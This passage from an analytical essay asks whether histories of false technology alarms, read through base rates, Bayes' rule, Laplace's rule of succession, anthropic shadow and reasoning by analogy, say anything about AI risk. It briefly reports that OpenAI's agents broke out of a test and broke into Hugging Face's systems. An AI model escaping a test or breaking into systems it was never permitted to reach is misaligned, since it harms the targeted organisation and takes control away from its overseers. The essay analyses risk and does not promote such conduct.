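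Some of the verdicts support him. Hansen and Tickner class monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. They put mobile phones among the unsettled cases, but a review for the World Health Organization in 2024 found no link with brain cancer. And they don't count the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as a false alarm, because no government restricted the vaccine. Their definition makes sense for judging regulators but is too narrow for judging fears, since that claim was false and frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they remain confident that false alarms are few.

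Hansen and Tickner's table allows a rougher count that is fairer to the critics. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there were 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so 65 per cent of the fears were justified. If the 32 unsettled cases were also false, the share falls to 37 per cent. Critics had picked out every case on the list as a false alarm, so few real risks would be expected among them, yet Hansen and Tickner judged almost a third to be real.

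A warning can also be true but exaggerated. *Health Scares*, a review of research on unfounded fears, lists hormone replacement therapy as an example, while Hansen and Tickner list the therapy's link to breast cancer as a real risk. Both can be right, because the review defines a scare by the gap between perceived and actual danger and says that many scares begin with a legitimate concern.

### From chemicals to AI

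The size of the danger matters a great deal for AI, where warnings range from lost jobs to human extinction. None of the warnings Mazur examined was about the end of civilisation, and even a true one meant only that some people would fall ill or die. His 58 per cent is therefore not the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and the fact that saccharin turned out to be harmless is no reason to lower that chance.

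Scientists can test a chemical on animals and then track the health of people exposed to it, so they eventually learn whether most chemicals are harmful. Researchers could study some harms from AI, such as the effect of chatbots on their users' mental health, in much the same way, and past health warnings are a reasonable reference class for those harms. They are a poor reference class for AI systems that escape human control, because researchers can't track outcomes across many civilisations exposed to such systems.

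The counts also leave out most of the fears that sceptics like to mention, such as those about trains and electric light. Nobody seems to have compiled a similar list of predictions that a technology would ruin society, with a verdict on each. The second premise of the "nothing is new" argument therefore rests on anecdotes, and several of the most popular ones support it less than people think.

### Coffee, weaving and memory

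The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has compared the fear of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Coffee is harmless, but rulers who feared coffee houses were mostly worried about what people said in them. In December 1675 Charles II ordered every coffee house in England to close, saying that people met there to spread scandalous reports about his government. A great outcry made him back down within days, before the ban took effect.

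The king was right about what went on in coffee houses. In 1659, in the last months of England's republic, a club met at one in London to debate a republican constitution. In Paris on 12 July 1789, the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy, two days before the storming of the Bastille. But other warnings about coffee were foolish, such as the complaint in a 1674 pamphlet, written in the name of London's wives, that it made their husbands impotent. Whether the fear of coffee proved right therefore depends on which fear one counts.

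*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 post by the blogger algon33, reviews the usual examples of foolish alarm, including coffee houses, books, television and textile machines. It concludes that the change people dreaded did happen in each case. In the blogger's view, the benefits were larger than the harms, so later generations remember the warnings as silly.

The textile workers' fears are the easiest to check. By common estimates, the number of handloom cotton weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 around 1820 to little more than 40,000 by 1850. The machines made cloth cheap and created other jobs, but the weavers were right to fear for their own jobs.

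Writing almost certainly reduced memorisation too, as King Thamus predicted in Plato's story. In 1935 the American scholar Milman Parry met Avdo Međedović, an illiterate Montenegrin farmer who dictated an epic of more than 12,000 lines. Parry's assistant, Albert Lord, later argued that such singers did not recall a song word for word but rebuilt it from stock phrases at each performance. He also argued that the art died once singers began learning fixed texts from books. So people who learned to read may have lost a way of composing songs as much as a way of remembering them.

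*The Doomers Were Right* applies such a loose standard, though, that almost any warning would count as having come true. It gives no evidence that television made people worse at reading difficult books. It even finds some truth in the panic over Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game that some Americans thought would lead children to the devil, because stories with a devil as the hero no longer shock people.

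The post is more convincing about who judges whether the changes were good. The blogger admits that people in the past might think our lives impoverished, since we no longer recite poetry or sing together as they did. We grew up with the changes they feared, so we tend to think they were worth it. Charles II would hardly have agreed that free political debate was a benefit. People may come to see some of the changes AI brings in the same way, but extinction would leave nobody to make that judgment.

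### Machines that nobody built

Grey goo, the swarm of self-copying machines on Boran's list of foolish fears, is a stronger precedent for sceptics. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler promoted tiny machines that he expected to build almost anything by putting molecules together. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread faster than anyone could stop them. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine Wired that researchers should give up work on technologies this dangerous. A few years later, campaigners were asking for strict international control of machines they thought might arrive within a decade.

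Nobody built the self-copying machines that Drexler described, and doing so proved far beyond what laboratories could do. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that such machines could not handle atoms in the way Drexler claimed. In 2004 Drexler himself wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves.

The fear of grey goo resembles the fear of AI in ways that should worry people who warn about AI. It came from people who knew the subject and wanted the technology to succeed, and it depended on a chain of steps that each sounded plausible. Some who took it seriously, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, became prominent in warning about AI.

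But the grey goo warning was never tested, because the technology stalled before anyone showed that self-copying machines would be safe. AI has not stalled, and companies already sell systems that write software and act on their own. A sceptic who cites grey goo therefore has to argue that some later step in AI, such as recursive self-improvement, will prove as hard as molecular machinery did. It may, but that is an engineering question, and the failure of a different technology is weak evidence about it.

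### When prevention hides the danger

A true warning can look false when people act on it in time. Suppose experts give 20 warnings, of which 10 are true, and governments fix the problem in 6 of those 10 cases. Only 4 disasters happen, so someone who counts disasters will conclude that 20 per cent of the warnings were right, when the real figure is 50 per cent.

The warning about bacon may have later looked unfounded because producers had acted on it. In the late 1970s, American scientists worried that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, could form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal kind of food poisoning, and a ban might have brought it back. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had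 no measurable amount of the suspect substances. Twenty years later, two critics of over-regulation named the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. Nobody knows how many cancers the change prevented, but the lack of an epidemic among people who ate the reformulated bacon doesn't show that the old recipe was safe.

Acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer are also on Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms. The book that dismissed the ozone problem, published in 1994, also said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. Governments had agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs, and by 1994 Congress had limited the pollution that causes acid rain. In 1996 federal researchers reported that acid rain had already damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States and might damage more if the pollution did not fall.

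Anyone whose prediction fails can also use prevention as an excuse, by saying that the warning worked. Pitcher credits preparation for the fact that Britain had few serious failures from the Millennium Bug. But Italy and South Korea prepared much less and also had few, which suggests that some of the British effort was unnecessary. The comparison isn't quite fair, because countries that started late could use software that others had already repaired.

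To tell prevention from a false alarm, we need evidence of the danger that doesn't depend on how things turned out. Chemists could measure what was in the bacon before and after 1978. Americans could see from West Germany what thalidomide would have done to more of their own children if Frances Kelsey had approved it. This will be harder with AI. If nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon, some people will credit the safeguards that developers added to their models in 2025 and others will call the fear a false alarm, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the safeguards.

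### Who is warning about AI

Mazur's signs are most useful before anyone knows whether a warning is true, as with AI now. One of the most prominent warnings of 2026 came on 13 July, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, as saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years". Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that societies will have so little time.

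On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

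That day, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied the list of signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, and 267 people had signed anonymously. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a calculation that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. Many of those who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, so these figures don't show that they disagreed with it.

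Neither warning fits the category that Mazur found most often proved right, which was reports of ordinary research by scientists at recognised institutions. Many of the letter's signatories are scientists at such institutions, but they didn't have to show evidence to sign it. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before comes closer to a research report, but others couldn't check all of it because Anthropic had redacted parts.

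The warnings also came as part of a series. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces it from Anthropic's announcement about Mythos in April. In June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test. By Mazur's rule, this should lower our confidence in the warnings. But he was thinking of news about other health threats, which might make editors and readers quick to believe a weak claim. A series of reports about one technology could also mean that the evidence against it is growing.

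Mazur compared scientists with officials and campaigners, but people who warn about something they are building don't fit neatly into any of those groups. The best-known precedent is the Franck Report of June 1945, in which seven scientists working on the American atomic bomb, led by the physicist James Franck, advised against using it on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first on a desert or a barren island. They feared that a surprise attack would ruin the chance of international control and start an arms race, and they expected other countries to catch up within years. The government dropped the bomb on Hiroshima that August. The scientists were right that an arms race was coming, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, but nobody can know whether a demonstration would have prevented it.

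People who build a technology have also been wrong about its dangers. The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 relaxed their rules after the microbes they feared did not appear, and the self-copying machines Drexler warned about were never built. Builders can see dangers that outsiders miss, but they may also overestimate how powerful their invention will be.

Franck and his colleagues had nothing to sell, but in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix argue that the leaders of AI companies do. In a moral panic of the kind Cohen described, respectable outsiders denounce a group with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic over AI is inverted, because the people raising the alarm make and sell the product. A company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful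 the technology is. Strict licensing would burden small competitors more than established companies. And while the public argues about machines escaping control, it pays less attention to the strain that data centres put on power and water supplies.

Others have raised similar doubts about the economists. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their statement, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organise it. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, objects that company executives signed a call for guardrails that gives nobody in particular the duty to build or pay for them.

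These motives are real and a good reason to discount what executives say about the power of their products. They explain other people's warnings less well. Most of the economists don't work for AI companies, and Luccioni and LaCroix mention that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of an existential risk. The employees' letter was also a poor way to advertise AI products. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants AI development to stop, complained that it played down the danger. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find.

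Companies in earlier cases usually had an incentive to play down hazards. The makers of leaded petrol paid for research that defended it, and Hansen and Tickner describe industries that recruited scientists to deny a hazard whether or not it was real. An AI company can gain from sounding frightened in public and still have reasons to hide an embarrassing failure, so evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word deserves the most weight. The attack on Hugging Face was not just a marketing story, because Nolan reported that Hugging Face had detected it, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Luccioni and LaCroix think that talk of "rogue" agents turned the attack from a failure of OpenAI's security into a quirk of its software, which is a fair complaint about who should answer for it.

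## What a record of false alarms can prove

Even if sceptics are right that people greeted every new technology with fears that nearly always proved mistaken, they would still need an argument connecting that history to AI. Scott Alexander looked for one in a 2024 essay about people who answer warnings about AI by recalling that others once feared coffee. He compared this reasoning to arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. But intelligent people he respected kept using it, so he tried to work out what they might mean.

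### Readings of the coffee argument

The alarm over coffee shows that a fear can be wrong. That answers someone who is absolutely certain of disaster, but hardly anyone is. One mistaken fear is no reason to expect the next one to be mistaken, just as one lottery winner is no reason to expect the next ticket to win.

People who cite past false alarms, like the one over coffee, might have a general rule in mind, such as that most technologies turn out fine. Alexander objects that the same people cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. If the rule is that prophecies of doom always fail, coffee is an odd example, since nobody predicted that it would kill everyone. Most of the other failed prophecies were only that a great many people would die, which does sometimes happen, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

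The coffee example might also remind someone of the scares over marijuana and violent video games, and lead them to conclude that people often worry about nothing. But another listener could think of tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which people worried about too little until they had done great harm. To choose between these sets of examples, we would need to know whether needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander suspects that nobody has counted and that perhaps nobody could. Mazur's count of health warnings gives only part of the answer, because it leaves out dangers that no one warned about.

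Or coffee might be one small piece of evidence in a larger case. Alexander imagines a writer who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a war depends on a hundred such factors, each side will be ahead on some, so a writer looking for Russian advantages would have found one whichever side was stronger. The tanks would be slight evidence if the writer had picked a factor at random. Similarly, anyone who searches history for a silly fear will find one, whether most fears were silly or only a few.

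Alexander then noticed that he had once liked an argument of the same form. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is meant to make people less sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But experts have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. Rutherford's mistake is about as good a reason to expect superintelligence as the false alarm over coffee is to expect AI to be safe. Alexander admits that he doesn't immediately see the flaw when people on his own side argue this way.

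### What universal alarm does to the odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to calculate how much an alarm should change anyone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of danger after the alarm = odds before × (chance of alarm if the technology is dangerous ÷ chance of alarm if it is safe)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that one new technology in ten is dangerous, so the odds of danger are 1 to 9. If people raise the alarm over every technology, the chance of alarm is 100 per cent whether the technology is dangerous or safe, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the chance of danger is still 10 per cent after the alarm.

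Now suppose that people raise the alarm over 95 per cent of dangerous technologies and 60 per cent of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58, so an alarm raises the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent. Out of 1,000 technologies, 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 540 of the 900 safe ones cause alarm, so 95 of the 635 technologies that cause alarm are dangerous. A lack of alarm would be much more informative, because only 5 of the 365 technologies that alarm nobody are dangerous, or 1.4 per cent.

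Even if people panic about every new technology, their panic is no reason to think that AI is safe. A smoke detector that beeps all day is useless for detecting fires, but its beeping doesn't make a fire less likely. Alarm would be reassuring only if people feared safe technologies more often than dangerous ones. That could happen, since the makers of leaded petrol worked hard to keep the public calm about a real hazard. If we swap the two percentages, so that people fear 60 per cent of dangerous technologies and 95 per cent of safe ones, alarm lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent. But such a difference would contradict the claim that every technology causes alarm.

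People who cite past false alarms are right that, if every new technology caused alarm, any case for danger based on how many people are worried would be weaker. If people would also tell pollsters they were worried about a harmless machine, Quinnipiac's finding that most Americans are concerned about human survival is almost worthless as evidence about AI. A long list of signatures on an open letter has the same weakness, unless the signatories know something that other people don't. Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous needs to give reasons that would be hard to give about a safe technology.

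How precisely we describe the alarm also matters. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers protested about overhead electric wires after several people were electrocuted, but nobody seems to have seriously argued that either would wipe out humanity. Warnings of extinction from people building the technology are much rarer, so the likelihood ratio for them could be well above 1. It can't be enormous, because grey goo also alarmed people who knew the subject.

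History could well lower the starting figure of 10 per cent. If nearly all technologies have been safe, the chance that a new one is dangerous should start low, whatever people felt about the earlier ones. So support for the "nothing is new" argument has to come from how those technologies turned out, and the long history of people fearing them adds none.

### How a collection of failures misleads

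Lists of foolish fears are a poor guide to how technologies turned out because of survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that remain in view because they turned out a certain way. Mazur judged 18 of his 31 warnings true. If an archivist kept only the warnings that had come to look ridiculous, the archive would hold the other 13, and a visitor would find no true ones. The visitor would see the same 13 whether the archivist had thrown away 180 true warnings or none, so the archive can't show how often warnings are right. A historian who collected only disasters that somebody had foreseen would make the opposite mistake and conclude that warnings are always right.

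Thomas (2024) gives an example about diet in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because anyone killed by a heart attack could not have been in the group. But if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, it would be good evidence. The ten people could be the same in both cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the researcher chose them.

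Familiar technologies are a selected sample too. People who say that everyone once feared trains and electricity are citing technologies we still use, and we would probably have given those up if they had been as bad as people feared. They don't mention passenger airships, which travellers abandoned after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

None of this shows that fears of technology are usually right. A biased sample can't establish how often such fears are right or wrong, and a fair one might still show that most were mistaken.

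### A hundred harmless technologies

Imagine that sceptics did have a fair sample, and that it contained 100 technologies, none of which had destroyed civilisation. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened in any of the cases so far. Suppose every technology has the same unknown chance, p, of destroying civilisation, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that n technologies in a row do no such harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long harmless run is very unlikely if p is high, so it makes high values of p implausible. The average of p, weighted by how plausible each value now is, comes to

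∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This result is part of Laplace's rule of succession. After 50 harmless technologies, the chance that the next one destroys civilisation is 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent. After 100 it is 1/102, or about 1.0 per cent.

These numbers are less reassuring than sceptics might hope. Few people would board an aeroplane that had a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and to lower the estimate to one in a million we would need a record of about a million harmless technologies. The estimate also depends on the starting assumptions and on how technologies are counted. Some statisticians prefer to begin by giving extra weight to values of p near 0 and 1, which roughly halves it. Nobody knows how to count technologies, and a list that included the zip fastener and every kind of plough might reach 5,000, which would lower the estimate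 to 0.02 per cent.

The rule's most important assumption is that the cases are alike. Adding the zip fastener to the list makes AI look safer only if AI and zip fasteners have the same chance of destroying civilisation. Laplace understood this limitation. He applied his rule to the sunrise and calculated that, after 5,000 years of sunrises, the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than that. Knowledge of how AI works could likewise justify much more confidence in its safety than the rule does, or much less. A sceptic who uses the rule to show that AI is safe assumes that AI is like earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute.

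The same difficulty arises with AI's short record. Kevin Roose, who moderated the DealBook Summit panel where Sarah Guo spoke, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) responds to this complaint with a story about a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 milligrams and then 500, and the patient is fine each time. He decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The earlier doses were poor evidence about the last one because it was larger. Alexander thinks critics make the same mistake when they dismiss warnings because AI models trained with 10²³ computing operations proved safe,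 and then so did models trained with ten times as many.

How much a false alarm should discredit a warning depends on how likely disaster was according to the warning. Suppose we think two theories are equally likely, one that each new step carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster and one that it carries none. Three steps then pass safely. Under the first theory, the probability of that was 0.98³, or about 94 per cent, so our belief in the theory falls only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. If the theory had put the chance of disaster at 90 per cent for each step, the probability of three safe steps would have been 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, and our belief in the theory would have fallen to about 0.1 per cent.

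Some warnings give no date or probability, so they can't lose credibility in this way, and that is a fair criticism of them. Others are specific, but their deadlines haven't passed. In 2023, Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. His forecast about radiologists had a shorter deadline and failed.

The drug story assumes that the danger grows with each step. Alexander thought this was obvious for AI, and wrote that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. Less than two years after he wrote that, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a system that can break into a company's computers may be very far from one that can end civilisation. Any drug is lethal at some dose, whereas nobody has shown that AI must eventually become able, or likely, to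 cause extinction.

### Why nobody finds an extinction in the record

However dangerous the past was, anyone looking back at it will find that humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was. Their main example is a volcanic eruption big enough to threaten the species.

Imagine 2,000 planets like the Earth. Each has an even chance of such an eruption within a given period, and its inhabitants have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. About 1,000 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 100 of those and on the 1,000 that had none. Historians on the 1,100 inhabited planets will therefore find a past eruption on only one planet in eleven, although the true chance was one in two. If every eruption left no survivors, the historians would never find one. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should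 have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this to prophets of doom. People can notice that a prophet was wrong only if their world has survived, so the post suggests that, for all we know, such prophets are good at predicting doom. If that were right, even Laplace's 1 per cent would be too low, and no number of failed prophecies could be evidence against the next one.

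But this reasoning ignores the fact that survival is itself evidence. Suppose there are 10,000 planets. Half are dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance of a fatal disaster each century, and half are safer, with a 10 per cent chance. After ten centuries, people are still alive on about 5 of the dangerous planets and about 1,740 of the safer ones. None of the surviving planets has had a fatal disaster, but only about 0.3 per cent of them are dangerous. The survivors should therefore conclude that they probably live on a safer planet.

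Thomas makes a general version of this objection. The historians on the 1,100 planets have reason to think eruptions are more common than their records suggest, because lucky planets are over-represented among the survivors. But their long survival also suggests that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reliable estimate over a long enough history.

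Survivors could not have observed their own extinction. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen the Earth's inhabitants die out, and would take their long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth know everything the Martian knows about the eruptions, so they should draw the same conclusion.

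A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* made a similar objection with a coin. Somebody flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and each heads brings some chance that a blue tile is painted red. People whose tile is still blue will have had fewer heads than average, but they should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads, because the tile's colour adds no information once they know the count. The post's author replied that people can see a red tile but can't observe their own extinction. The commenter accepted the difference but couldn't see why it should change the calculation. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another forum post, also finds that the full calculation gives the same estimate as ignoring the selection effect.

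The dispute isn't quite over. Thomas acknowledges that the result depends on contested choices about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Someone who assumes that observers exist and asks only what they would see learns nothing from a spotless record. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, thinks observers aren't special in this problem, and that the same logic applies to anything selected by an uncertain process. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, recommend using all the evidence a person has while remembering that it could have been different.

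The disagreement may also matter less in practice than it seems. Some people feared that particle colliders could trigger a collapse of the vacuum and destroy the Earth. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that natural particles had struck the Earth and Moon with more energy for about 4.5 billion years without causing such a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here if there had been one. Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date the Earth formed, and calculated that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's calculation, which does not correct for the problem, gives 4.5 billion years. Both limits are at 95 per cent confidence, and they differ by less than a factor of two.

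Sceptics can therefore probably count humanity's survival as evidence, and people who warn about AI shouldn't explain away failed prophecies by arguing that nobody would be around to notice if they had come true. But survival is evidence only about dangers that people have been exposed to. Ćirković and colleagues note that man-made hazards are generally difficult to learn about from deep history. Rocks preserve evidence of past asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

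### Choosing a class of cases

In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn described a man called John Smith, who was English and had tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be correct, but Smith belongs to both groups, and the difficulty of choosing which statistic to apply to him is called the reference-class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. If nobody has studied English people with tuberculosis, that advice doesn't settle Smith's case, and Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to study them. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also arises for people who define probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because they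 too have to decide which facts about Smith to take into account.

AI belongs to many classes too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) groups it with earlier predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, or global warming. Civilisation is still here, so the article concludes that demand for such apocalypses far exceeds supply. Lewis named a smaller class, technologies with the potential for existential catastrophe, whose only earlier member was nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule gives a different estimate for each class.

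| Reference class | Record so far | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 technologies of all kinds | None has destroyed civilisation | 1.0 per cent |
| 4 predictions that technology would destroy civilisation | None has come true | 16.7 per cent |
| 1 technology able to destroy civilisation | It has not done so | 33.3 per cent |

The last figure is unreliable because the rule gives 50 per cent with no cases at all, so with one case the answer comes mostly from the starting assumption. Four cases are not much better, and Palladium is too quick to count them all as failures. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so predictions of what a large one would do remain untested, and the planet is still getting warmer. The classes that most resemble AI are too small to give a useful number, while the class of all technologies is large because it includes so much that is unlike AI. Reichenbach's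 advice to study the narrow class doesn't help here, because we have no civilisations to study that have already built superintelligent AI.

### In defence of rules that nearly always work

People who can't settle on a class could instead rely on a rule of thumb, such as "this technology won't end the world". *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) illustrates the danger with a security guard in a shop that is almost never robbed. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it.

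In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano. Some of her advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm, while others always say that the volcano isn't erupting. She punishes the false alarms and promotes the advisers who are always right. Five centuries later only the second group is left, and when the volcano erupts they all say that it isn't erupting. Their agreement also gives a ruler false confidence, because it looks like several independent judgements when they are all following the same rule. Under Bayes' rule, reassurance given about every technology has a likelihood ratio of 1, just as alarm about every technology does.

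Mowshowitz nevertheless defends such rules in *Rock is Strong*. Alexander's essay also includes a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin and wait. Mowshowitz calculates that she might see 160,000 patients in a career and miss three cancers, one of them incurable. She spares everyone else much worry and needless treatment, so she may do better than a doctor who orders tests for everybody. This defence works because each mistake harms only one patient. A mistake about extinction would outweigh any number of needless precautions that the rule had avoided.

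His more general defence is that a sensible person can start from the rule and still respond to strong evidence. A guard who used to give every noise a 50 per cent chance of being a robber would do his job better with the rock beside him, as long as he got up when he heard something smash. Bayes' rule supports this. If only one noise in a thousand is a robber, the odds start at 1 to 999. A crash that is a thousand times as likely to come from a robber as from the wind raises the chance to about 50 per cent, so he should certainly go and look.

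Somebody could reasonably start by giving a new technology a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. To stay near that figure for AI, they would have to examine the evidence about AI, such as METR's measurements at Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face, and argue that this evidence is about as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous.

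## Where comparisons with earlier technologies hold and where they fail

A base rate gives every member of a class the same weight, so a zip fastener counts as much as an atomic bomb. Other people compare AI with a single earlier technology, such as printing or the power loom, and expect AI to turn out as that technology did. Philosophers and psychologists have studied when this kind of reasoning works, and their answer implies that the same comparison can support one conclusion and be worthless for another.

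### A test for analogies

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) uses Reid's argument to explain a distinction the philosopher Mary Hesse drew in the 1960s between horizontal and vertical relations. If the Earth's features are listed in one column and those of Mars in another, horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, such as both planets having moons. Vertical relations connect features within a column, such as any effect that having a moon has on a planet's ability to support life.

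Hesse argued that the vertical relations have to be causal, meaning that the features the two things share must have helped to produce the outcome in the first. Reid had plenty of likenesses but no reason to think that moons produce life. Hesse also thought that an analogy fails if the second thing lacks something essential to how the first one works. Physicists once understood heat by comparing it with a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's view they had to give up the comparison when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

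The psychologist Dedre Gentner reached a similar view by asking how people understand analogies. Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* that people prefer to carry over a connected system of relations rather than isolated facts. Nobody who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that its nucleus is yellow or hot. People do conclude that the nucleus is heavier than the electrons and attracts them, because those facts belong to a connected system. If a planet were heavier than the sun, for example, the sun would go round the planet.

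A comparison can mislead even when the two cases are very similar. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps something could live on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so microbes were more likely to live on Mars then than now.

Bartha's own test for an analogy requires a clear connection, in the old case, between the shared features and the outcome. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. Which differences matter depends on the conclusion. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter. This is a good reason to guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area, even though a box has a third dimension.

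By this test, Sarah Guo's remark that people once feared trains is no reason to relax about AI. People have feared both, but that isn't what made trains safe. In June 1889 runaway carriages killed about 80 people near Armagh in Ireland, and within three months Parliament had required passenger trains to have brakes that stop every carriage automatically if the train breaks apart. The comparison would be reassuring if a safeguard could work as well for AI as those brakes did for trains.

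Even a good analogy is fairly weak evidence. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that people typically use analogies on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for better arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and guessed that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal. He knew of no cause that connected those similarities with this attraction, so he proposed an experiment, and he turned out to be right. People can similarly check some comparisons with AI by watching its effects on jobs or elections, but nobody should run the experiment that would settle whether AI can cause extinction.

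### Printing

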